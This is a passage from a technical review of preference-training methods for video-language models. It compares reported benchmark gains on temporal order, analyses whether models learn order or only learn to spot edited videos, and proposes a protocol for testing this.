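Training LLaVA-Video on 32 frames instead of 16 increased its gains to 1.2 points on TVBench and 1.4 on TempCompass, and left VideoHallucer almost unchanged. Larger gains are expected because more frames give the model more evidence about order, but the extra 0.3 and 0.6 points are too small to confirm that the added frames helped. RRPO kept its advantage on TVBench when Sarkar and Etemad varied the number of frames at test time, leading by 1.7 points with 32 frames, 1.2 with 64 and 1.9 with 128.

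### TEMPLE on a small and a larger model

Li and colleagues tested TEMPLE on the 2B and 7B versions of Qwen2-VL, each trained on 25,540 preference pairs and then on 60,000 SFT examples. The baseline models skipped the preference stage and were trained only on the same SFT examples. The table adds scores on TempCompass and two temporal categories of Video-MME to the Vinoground text scores given earlier.

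| Model and training | Vinoground text | TempCompass multiple choice | Temporal perception | Temporal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-VL-2B** | 26.4 | 64.6 | 54.5 | 34.5 |
| SFT | 27.4 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 32.8 |
| TEMPLE | 28.0 | 64.6 | 63.6 | 35.0 |
| **Qwen2-VL-7B** | 34.0 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 42.4 |
| SFT | 34.6 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 44.1 |
| TEMPLE | 37.2 | 71.4 | 74.5 | 45.2 |

The 2B model gained almost nothing. Its text score on Vinoground is 0.6 points above SFT, or three pairs out of 500, and still close to chance. Its score on TempCompass did not change. The preference pairs may be too hard for a model this small, or the captions it wrote for them may be too unreliable.

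The 7B model did better, scoring 2.6 points above SFT on Vinoground's text score. That is a difference of 13 pairs, just within the range that chance could produce. On TempCompass the model gained 1.8 points, of which 1.2 came from SFT alone. Scores on the general benchmarks changed little, with Video-MME 0.3 points above SFT and MLVU 1.2 points above.

Li and colleagues call the 7B model's gains in Video-MME's temporal categories significant. Its scores rose 3.6 points in perception and 2.8 in reasoning over the untrained model. These categories seem to be very small, since every perception score in the table is a multiple of 1/55 and every reasoning score is a multiple of 1/177. If the categories have 55 and 177 questions, the trained model answered two more perception questions and five more reasoning questions correctly than the untrained one. TEMPLE answered two more correctly than SFT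 in each category. SFT alone changed the 2B model's perception score by six questions, so differences of two are not evidence of better temporal understanding.

The design also doesn't show what the rejected captions contribute, because the TEMPLE model trains on detailed captions before SFT and the baseline never sees them. A baseline trained with SFT on the chosen captions, then on the same 60,000 examples, would separate the effect of good captions from the effect of contrasting them with rejected ones, as the equivalent comparison does for TPO.

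### TimeWarp with and without shuffling

Vani and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-Hound and Video-LLaMA3, on about 15,000 of their own preference pairs and 17,000 from LLaVA-Hound's preference data. The most informative baseline is DPO on those 17,000 pairs alone. The last column of the table shows results on TimeWar, their own multiple-choice benchmark, with videos in the original order.

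| Model and training | TVBench | TempCompass multiple choice | Vinoground text | Vinoground video | Vinoground group | TimeWar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-Hound**, SFT | 45.2 | 56.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| DPO baseline | 44.0 | 57.0 | 23.8 | 26.0 | 6.4 | 49.9 |
| TimeWarp, implicit | 40.2 | 55.7 | 33.2 | 21.2 | 8.0 | 61.0 |
| TimeWarp, explicit | 47.4 | 61.3 | 22.2 | 31.6 | 6.6 | 55.4 |
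| **Video-LLaMA3**, SFT | 43.6 | 63.9 | 31.8 | 29.2 | 10.2 | 53.9 |
| DPO baseline | 43.6 | 64.0 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 11.8 | 55.0 |
| TimeWarp, implicit | 43.1 | 64.6 | 33.2 | 35.0 | 11.4 | 54.7 |
| TimeWarp, explicit | 43.5 | 65.6 | 33.4 | 27.4 | 7.8 | 56.4 |

The explicit version, which rearranges scenes, improved on the DPO baseline with LLaVA-Hound by 3.4 points on TVBench, 4.3 on TempCompass and 5.6 on Vinoground's video score, which measures how often the model picks the right video. These are among the largest temporal gains from the four methods. But the text score fell by 1.6 points, and the group score, which measures how often the model matches whole pairs, stayed at 6.6%, about the chance of guessing four coin flips correctly. If the model's text and video answers were independent, its scores of 22.2% and 31.6% would give a group score of 7.0%.

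The gains mostly disappear with Video-LLaMA3, the newer model. Its TVBench score didn't change, its TempCompass score rose by 1.6 points, and all three Vinoground scores fell. The Vinoground group score dropped from 11.8 to 7.8, a loss of 20 pairs, which is more than chance would likely produce under the assumption above. Neither model improved on every score, despite the abstract's claim of an improvement across seven benchmarks.

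With LLaVA-Hound, the implicit version, which doesn't shuffle anything, beat the explicit one by 5.6 points on TimeWar. It also led on the benchmark's shuffled videos, 60.2 to 55.1. Vani and colleagues wrote TimeWar's questions with a variation of the prompts behind their training data, so any bias in the benchmark should favour the explicit version. A large gain on this benchmark therefore doesn't require rearranged scenes.

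However, the implicit version scored 7.2 points below the explicit one on TVBench and also trailed on TempCompass multiple choice and Vinoground's video score. It led by 11 points on Vinoground's text score. With Video-LLaMA3, the explicit version led by 1.7 points on TimeWar, while the implicit version led by 7.6 on Vinoground's video score. Shuffling had no consistent advantage across the two models.

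Some results on other benchmarks suggest that training also changed how LLaVA-Hound answers questions in general. On NExT-QA, which includes questions about causes, it scored 64.8 after SFT, 49.8 after the DPO baseline, 55.3 with explicit TimeWarp and 72.0 with implicit TimeWarp. Differences this large are unlikely to come from temporal understanding alone. On Perception Test, another video benchmark, it scored 52.7 with the DPO baseline, 57.6 with explicit TimeWarp and 56.7 with implicit TimeWarp, so most of that gain didn't require rearranged scenes either.

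The baseline also trained for fewer steps, about 650 compared with 1,200 for TimeWarp. A run with 15,000 additional ordinary pairs would show how much of the gain comes from more data alone.

### Newer and larger models

Most of these base models date from 2024 and early 2025. In an appendix, Li and colleagues apply TEMPLE to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MiMo-VL-7B, which was released in 2025, and report that it beat SFT on all three Vinoground scores for both models. By contrast, pairs generated by Qwen2-VL-7B lowered Qwen2.5-VL's video and group scores. The appendix results presumably use pairs that each model generated for itself, so they fit the view that pairs work best on the model that generated them.

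The same appendix includes a second re-test of TPO, this time applied after SFT, and a similar test of LLaVA-Hound's method. The averages below cover two groups of benchmarks.

| Training | General average | Temporal average |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPLE | 59.10 | 47.31 |
| SFT, then TPO | 58.82 | 46.11 |
| SFT, then LLaVA-Hound's method | 58.40 | 46.34 |

All three methods beat SFT alone on both averages, so this re-test is more favorable to TPO than the one by Sarkar and Etemad. TEMPLE beat TPO by 1.2 points on the temporal average and 0.3 on the general one. It did better than the other two methods on Vinoground but worse on LongVideoBench and TempCompass. Li and colleagues used TEMPLE's training settings for all three, which may have put the other two at a disadvantage. Combining TEMPLE with either of them improved the results further.

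Choosing a stronger base model can matter more than adding preference pairs. In the TimeWarp paper's tests, VideoChat-Flash scored 55.8 on Vinoground's text score and 21.8 on its group score without TimeWarp training. The models that Vani and colleagues trained reached at most 34.8 and 12.0.

Size has a similar effect on VidHalluc. Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *SPOD* that Qwen2.5-VL's score for ranking scenes in order rises from 59.2 with 7 billion parameters to 84.0 with 72 billion. Their method involves no training. While the model runs, it strengthens the part of the internal signal that changes between frames and weakens the static part. This raised the ranking score by 9.1 points for the 7B model but only 1.7 for the 72B model. The 7B model's overall VidHalluc score rose from 64.2 to 73.5.

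RRPO's largest gain on VidHalluc was 4.4 points, but the models and test settings differ too much for a direct comparison. Lin and colleagues argue that video models already hold evidence about time that they don't fully use. If so, some of the gains from preference training may come from better use of that evidence, and a stronger model would gain less.

EventHallusion has a related problem, because current models have little room to improve on part of it. In the same tests, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 98.0% on the questions with misleading content, compared with 46.1% for the older VideoLLaMA2. Qwen scored only 39.4% on videos that mix common and unusual events, so an average over the whole benchmark hides that one part is nearly solved while another is still hard.

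## Testing whether a model learned order or learned to spot the perturbation

A model trained on perturbed video can score higher on temporal benchmarks because it has learned to read order, or because it has learned a shortcut that the training pairs allow. Developers can rarely tell which from a benchmark average. The shortcut they should test for depends on whether the rejected item in each training pair is a text or a video.

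### Two shortcuts

When the perturbation is used to build rejected responses, the model sees only intact videos during training, so any cue that gives away the rejected response has to be in the text. Rejected responses may be vaguer or shorter than chosen ones, leave out details, or contradict themselves.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found cues of this kind in the preference data behind multimodal reward models, which score responses to images. Removing the images in training or testing lowered accuracy only slightly on data similar to the training set, but the text cues stopped working on other data. The small drop fits the mDPO result, in which a model trained on image preferences did about as well without the images.

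When the rejected side of a pair differs only in its video, both sides have the same wording, so the model can't use the text to tell them apart. It can instead learn to detect signs of editing, such as abrupt cuts, and lower the probability of any answer to a video that has them.

If a model learned only text cues, it should gain about as much from the same training with every frame blanked out. A model that learned only to detect edits should answer questions about unedited videos as it did before training, so edit detection alone can't explain a gain on those videos. It could still raise scores on edited test videos, such as the reversed and joined clips in TempCompass.

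### How much detection lowers the loss

The figures here are calculated from the VDPO loss, not measured. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model has learned nothing about order, but it recognises edited videos and lowers the log-probability of every answer to them by 20 nats (natural-log units). The log-ratio is then 0 for the intact video and −20 for the edited one. The margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss falls from 0.69 to $\log(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.13.

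A drop of 20 nats makes an answer almost 500 million times less likely, but a long answer can lose that much through a small drop at each token. Over 60 tokens, the drop is a third of a nat per token, which cuts each token's probability by about 28%. The lost probability moves to other text, which can include text that appears in none of the training pairs, such as a remark that the video jumps around.

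An anchor like mDPO's would not prevent a model from learning to spot the perturbation, because it applies to the correct response only with the intact video. PaMi-VDPO's weights could even encourage this, because they give the most weight to the edited video that changes the model's output most. A model that has learned to detect shuffling changes its output for a shuffled video even when the question is about the colour of a pan, which shuffling does not affect.

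A better defence is to use the edited video as the chosen input too, with its own correct answer. Let $y$ be the correct answer for the intact video $V$, and $y'$ the correct answer for the edited video $V'$. The loss for the two items together is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sym}}=-\tfrac12\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y\mid V)-\rho(y\mid V')]\big)+\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y'\mid V')-\rho(y'\mid V)]\big)\Big]
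$$

The detector still gains on the first item. On the second, it lowers the probability of the chosen side, so the margin is −2 and the loss is $\log(1+e^{2})$, or 2.13. The average loss is 1.13, compared with 0.69 for a model that has learned nothing. Lowering that probability by any amount raises the average above 0.69, so training would tend to undo the change.

| What the model does | Intact video chosen | Edited video chosen | Average loss |
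|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Lowers every answer to an edited video by 20 nats | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.13 |
| Reads the order and lowers the wrong answer to each video by 20 nats | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Spots the edit, assumes an unusual order, and lowers the usual answer | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The last row assumes that the model also lowers the unusual answer by 20 nats when it finds no edit. If every intact video shows the usual order and every edited one doesn't, this rule works as well as reading the order. Symmetry removes the crude detector but not this rule, so the developer also needs edited videos that keep the usual order, or events with no usual order.

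With two ordinary DPO pairs, one for each video, the crude detector instead leaves the loss at 0.69. Both responses in a pair belong to the same video, so a reduction applied to every answer cancels out. Training then neither rewards nor punishes detection, although the rule in the last row would still work.

For still images, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue for symmetry in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*. They point out that a model can reject a cropped or noisy picture because it looks unrealistic, without checking the details the text mentions. Most of their own contrasting images are edited or generated, which could leave similar traces, so they use each image as the correct one for its own text. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) also adds a symmetrical term to discourage shortcuts. *Learning from Fine-Grained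 Visual Discrepancies* gives the simpler symmetrical loss used above for images, and the objection about the missing $Z$ terms still applies to it.

Wu, Sun and colleagues report better results than mDPO, but the comparison they emphasise changes both the training data and the loss, so it supports their method as a whole without showing how much the symmetry contributes.

### Black borders and camera movement

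Shortcuts of this kind have appeared before in video research. In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to tell whether a video was running forwards or backwards. The network received only optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves between frames. On UCF101, a collection of human action clips, the network was right 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

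About 46% of the videos had black borders. Compression leaves faint brightness variations there, which change differently when the video runs backwards. When Wei and colleagues made the borders completely black, accuracy fell to 90%.

They then grouped the 1,000 videos on which the network was most confident. In some groups, the camera consistently tilted down or zoomed in, so the network could use film-making habits to tell the direction of time. On the videos they could stabilise, removing the camera movement lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%, a loss of about a third of the network's advantage over guessing.

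Video compression had little effect on accuracy in tests by Wei and colleagues. They collected 16,900 shots without the usual compression between frames, then compressed copies forwards and backwards. Accuracy stayed between 58% and 59% whichever version they used for training and testing.

The network had also learned to judge temporal order, though the artificial cues made this ability look much stronger than it was. On two larger datasets without borders or camera movement, its best accuracy was 81% and 79%, close to the 81% and 83% that people achieved.

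One of the tasks Xue and colleagues use to train ArrowRL shows the model a clip and its reversal, separated by two seconds of black, and asks which segment runs backwards, so the task itself is to spot the perturbation. The clips come from UCF101, so the same borders and camera movements could reveal the answer unless the developer removes them. A video-language model that samples few frames may miss faint changes in a border, but it can still detect a zoom.

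### Asking for the order on screen

TemRobBench, by Liang and colleagues, is the closest direct test of whether a model's answer follows the order of events in the video or the order in which they usually happen. It uses 562 how-to videos from COIN, a YouTube dataset with hand-annotated steps. The videos average 107 seconds and 6.4 events. Liang and colleagues rearrange the clips of the different events, then ask the model for the sequence of events in the video.

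If the omelette video shows the cook cracking, pouring, whisking and folding, the correct option lists the steps in that order. The decoy gives the original order, with whisking before pouring, which a model relying on common sense would choose. The other two options match neither order.

The table gives results for five of the 16 models, in percent. The "flip rate" is the share of correct answers on unedited videos that change to the decoy after the shuffle. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy on unedited videos and the reported share of those correct answers that become wrong.

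| Model | Unedited video | Shuffled video | Flip rate | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 16.8 | 82.3 | 5.6 |
| InternVL-2.5, larger version | 60.7 | 24.7 | 85.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 54.9 | 24.6 | 83.7 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 48.0 | 29.2 | 72.2 | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-Hound | 35.3 | 26.5 | 60.3 | 5.3 |

A model that guessed on both versions would get both right 6.25% of the time. All 16 models score between 2.4% and 8.7%, so their accuracy on unedited videos is weak evidence that they can follow the order. GPT-4o does best on the unedited videos and worst on the shuffled ones, probably because it has best learned how such tasks usually go. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

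The flip rate also depends on the size of the change. It was close to 100% when Liang and colleagues swapped two neighbouring events once, and lower when they made several random swaps. They suggest that a model processes a lightly edited video superficially and defaults to the usual order of events.

About 38% of the questions leave the video unchanged and add a misleading list of events to the prompt. This lowered GPT-4o's score from 83.6% to 57.9% and LLaVA-OneVision's from 81.8% to 21.2%.

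### PanoDPO's results on TemRobBench

To reduce the effect of lucky guesses, Liang and colleagues ask each question four times, with the correct option in a different position each time. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly at least three times. They call the resulting score "true accuracy". The table shows how training changed this score for LLaVA-OneVision on the shuffled videos.

| Training | True accuracy | Flip rate |
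|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.8 | 72.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | 9.6 | 69.4 |
| PanoDPO without rejected videos | 12.4 | 61.0 |
| PanoDPO with cropped frames | 13.7 | 59.7 |
| PanoDPO with blanked frames | 14.3 | 60.4 |
| PanoDPO with shuffled frames | 16.6 | 55.5 |

Telling the model in the prompt to rely on the video had almost no effect, with a true accuracy of 8.9. PanoDPO with shuffled frames nearly doubled the score, a gain of 7.8 points. But almost half of that gain remained when Liang and colleagues removed the rejected videos, and cropping or blanking frames instead of shuffling them added another one or two points. Shuffling beat the better of these alternatives by 2.3 points, or about 24 of the roughly 1,045 questions about shuffled videos. That difference is the part of the gain most likely to depend on temporal order, but it comes from a single training run of each kind.

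A model that guesses afresh in each round would have a true accuracy of 5.1%. A model that can't read the order, but notices that the video has been edited and so avoids the usual sequence, would do better. Its true accuracy would be 11.1% if it guesses among the other three options in each round, and 33.3% if it picks one of the three sequences and sticks to it wherever it appears. LLaVA-OneVision's 16.6% falls between 11.1% and 33.3%, so the score alone can't rule out that the model detected the edit without reading the order.

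Two details make it less likely that the model is detecting the perturbation. PanoDPO shuffles single frames in training, while TemRobBench rearranges whole clips, which leaves far fewer unnatural jumps. The model also gets only 32 frames per video, about one every 3.3 seconds. At that spacing, even an unperturbed how-to video changes abruptly between frames, so a join between clips is hard to distinguish from an ordinary cut.

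LLaVA-Hound's true accuracy rose from 0.7% to 8.9%. Its starting score was far below the 5.1% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it often chose the same letter regardless of which answer the letter labeled. Doing so gets exactly one round in four right. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model doing this less often. Its flip rate on shuffled videos fell only from 60.3 to 56.4.

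Liang and colleagues don't report accuracy on the unedited videos after training, though they must have measured it, because the flip rate depends on it. That accuracy would have fallen if training had only taught the model to reject the usual order. A model that reads the order should do well on both the unedited and the edited videos.

PanoDPO also improved LLaVA-OneVision on general benchmarks of ordinary footage. Its score rose from 58.2 to 60.9 on Video-MME, from 55.6 to 58.9 on LongVideoBench and from 56.6 to 59.8 on ActivityNet-QA, while standard DPO gained about one point or less on each. A model that had only learned to detect edits would not make these gains. They suggest that the model makes better use of the video in general, but they don't show that it learned order, because few of these questions depend on order.

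### TimeWarp's yes-or-no questions

Vani and colleagues tested order more simply. They took 500 FineVideo videos with at least four described events and paired a middle event with one that came before or after it. The other event was next to the middle one, two places away or further. For each pair, the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to four statements about which event came first.

LLaVA-Hound and Video-LLaMA3 scored almost perfectly when only one or two of the four answers had to be right, largely because they answered "no", which is correct for the two false statements. When all four had to be right, their accuracy was below 1%. Random guessing would score 6.25%, so the result reflects a strong bias towards "no" as well as any weakness at reading order.

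The paper's description of the test contains an inconsistency that could also explain the low score. The table applies its wording to the omelette video, where whisking comes before pouring.

| Statement | Printed label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Whisking occurs before pouring | True | True |
| Whisking occurs after pouring | False | False |
| Pouring occurs before whisking | True | False |
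| Pouring occurs after whisking | False | True |

The symbols beside these statements give the right labels, so the mistake may be only in the wording. But if the code used the statements as worded, a model that read the order perfectly would get only two of the four right and never pass. So the figure of less than 1% is not reliable evidence until someone checks the code.

For their main comparison, Vani and colleagues required three of the four answers to be right, or five of eight when they combined "before" and "after". Training improved LLaVA-Hound by a steady 2% to 3%. Video-LLaMA3 got slightly worse in most categories, but better when the events were far apart.

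They suggest that Video-LLaMA3 could already guess the order of nearby events from common sense, and that training disrupted this by making it rely on the video. If so, the model lost a useful way of guessing before it had learned a better one. The changes are small, though, and could also come from a shift in how often the models answer "no". A model that always answers "no" gets two of four right and fails the three-of-four test, while random guessing passes 31% of the time. LLaVA-Hound could have improved just by answering "yes" more often.

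TimeWarp's models never saw a rearranged video during DPO, so edit detection can't explain these results.

### Requiring some answers to survive the edit

*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* introduces CRPO, which trains on both the original and the edited video. It uses reinforcement learning but addresses the same detection problem.

Before training, a text-only model classifies each question and answer by whether mirroring the video or playing it backwards would change the answer. CRPO rewards the correct answer on the original video. It rewards any different answer on the edited video if the edit should change the answer, and the same answer if it shouldn't. It also adds a bonus for success on one video, proportional to how often the model being trained answers as expected on the other.

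A model that detected edits and lowered the probability of every answer to an edited video would lose the reward on questions that don't depend on time, such as the colour of the pan. But it could take a subtler shortcut by spotting the edit, recognising a question about time and giving any answer but the original one. If a text-only model can tell which questions are about time, so can the model in training. CRPO even provides a "none of the above" option, because the correct answer for the edited video may not be on the list.

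The paper's test, DyBench, is stricter than its training reward. It contains 3,014 videos in closely matched pairs, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos in a pair. Avoiding the usual answer isn't enough when there are several other options. Part of the benchmark uses videos with reordered segments, an edit that CRPO never uses in training. The paper reports gains on these items for Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

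Those gains are better evidence that the model learned order than a gain on reversed videos would be, because detecting mirrored or reversed footage would not obviously help with reordered segments. CRPO's training is still closely related to the test, since playing a video backwards also reverses the order of its events. The result also doesn't apply to VDPO, which has no questions whose answers must stay the same after the edit.

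### Order, or closer attention to the video

Of the results above, CRPO's and the 2.3-point advantage of shuffling on TemRobBench are the best evidence that perturbing time teaches a model something about time. The evidence against a large effect comes mostly from controls. In RRPO's ablation, shuffling without masks left the average unchanged, and TimeWarp's implicit variant, which doesn't rearrange any scenes, sometimes beat the explicit one. In the independent re-test of TPO on LLaVA-Video, scores on two temporal benchmarks stayed almost the same.

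There is less evidence that models learn to detect edits. Doing so can lower the one-sided loss, and it would explain why *PaMi-VDPO* gained so little from unrecognisable videos. But a model can also reject an unrelated clip by noticing that its content doesn't fit the response, so this result doesn't establish that models detect edits.

A developer could reply that the mechanism matters little, because training that makes a model attend more closely to the video and hallucinate less is useful even if the model still can't order events. PanoDPO's general gains and the larger improvements on hallucination tests support this. It is a good reply for someone who mainly wants fewer false claims about objects and actions.

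The reply is weaker for someone who needs the order to be right, such as to check whether a worker switched off a machine before opening it. TemRobBench's results suggest that a model will often report the usual procedure in such a case. The reply also removes much of the reason to perturb time, since masks or another clip from the same video might improve attention as much. It doesn't justify a model that has only learned to spot the perturbation, either, because films, news reports and social media clips are full of cuts, and a model that becomes less confident in its answers after every cut would get worse at describing them.

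### A test protocol

For the first test, before training the video model, a developer can train a small text-only classifier on most of the pairs to pick the chosen response from the question and the two texts, then test it on pairs from other videos. With 1,000 test pairs, guessing would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. A trained classifier can find patterns specific to the dataset that the general language model used in the earlier check on a sample might miss. A score of 80% would mean that the text alone often gives away the chosen response, though the video model may not learn to rely on this. Training a copy of the video model with blank frames would show how much of the benchmark gain needs no video.

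For rejected videos, the equivalent is a classifier that is given the two videos without the question or response and picks the edited one. *The Devil Is in the Details* reports the text-only comparison for image preferences. Neither Vani and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues report one for their video pairs.

The second test adds harmless cuts to the chosen videos. The developer removes half a second at several points, keeping the events in order, and measures the log-probability of the correct answer before and after. It should change little if the model learned order, but in the worked example it would fall by up to 20 nats if the model learned to detect cuts. The question has to be about order, because a model can learn to treat questions about colour differently. The developer can also fix the problem by including harmless cuts in training, since a cut then no longer reveals which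 video is the rejected one. CRPO's unchanged answers come closest to this remedy, but they apply only to questions that don't depend on the edit. CounterVid's joined clips also help, because both orders contain one cut.

Next, the developer tests the model on a perturbation that was not used in training. A model trained on shuffled clips could be tested on reversed clips, or on unedited footage of a cook who pours the egg before whisking it. The unedited footage is better because it has no edit to detect. CRPO ran this kind of test with reordered segments, and VistaDPO ran one with reversed videos. PanoDPO partly did so by training on shuffled frames and testing on shuffled clips. The set-up in *Perception Without Engagement* would also suit this test, because each training run uses only one of three perturbations and leaves the other two unseen.

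In the fourth test, the model sees each set of events in both orders and gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. Vinoground uses this paired scoring with natural footage, and TEMPLE and TimeWarp both report scores on it. DyBench, which is used to evaluate CRPO, also uses paired scoring. TimeWar has questions for normal and shuffled videos but scores them separately. There, explicit TimeWarp raised Video-LLaMA3's score over the DPO baseline by 1.4 points on normal videos and only 0.2 on shuffled ones. With LLaVA-Hound, it gained 5.4 points on both. Paired scoring would show whether the same model answers correctly for both versions of a video.

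*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) uses an easier measure, the share of answers to questions about order that stay the same when the frames are shuffled. With five options, random answers give about 0.2, and a value near 1 means that the model ignores the order. A low value doesn't show that the model reads the order correctly, because answers also change when the shuffle disrupts the model's processing or when the model merely detects the shuffle.

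The last test repeats the training with non-temporal negatives, replacing the shuffle with crops, masks or blank frames while keeping the videos, questions, responses and number of steps the same. PanoDPO's comparison of shuffled, cropped and blanked frames is the clearest example because it evaluates the models on questions about order. PaMi-VDPO compares temporal and visual changes, and RRPO compares masks with shuffling, but both rely mainly on broader benchmarks. The perturbations should also be similar in strength. PanoDPO crops 20% of each frame but blanks 50% of the frames, and neither is obviously as disruptive as a full shuffle.

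A stricter control uses videos with harmless cuts as the rejected inputs. Both videos in each pair show the same events in the same sequence, so the pairs contain no information about order. If training on these pairs raises a temporal score as much as shuffling does, the gain from shuffling isn't evidence that the model learned order. Each version needs several training runs, because a different random seed could hide or produce an effect of two or three points.
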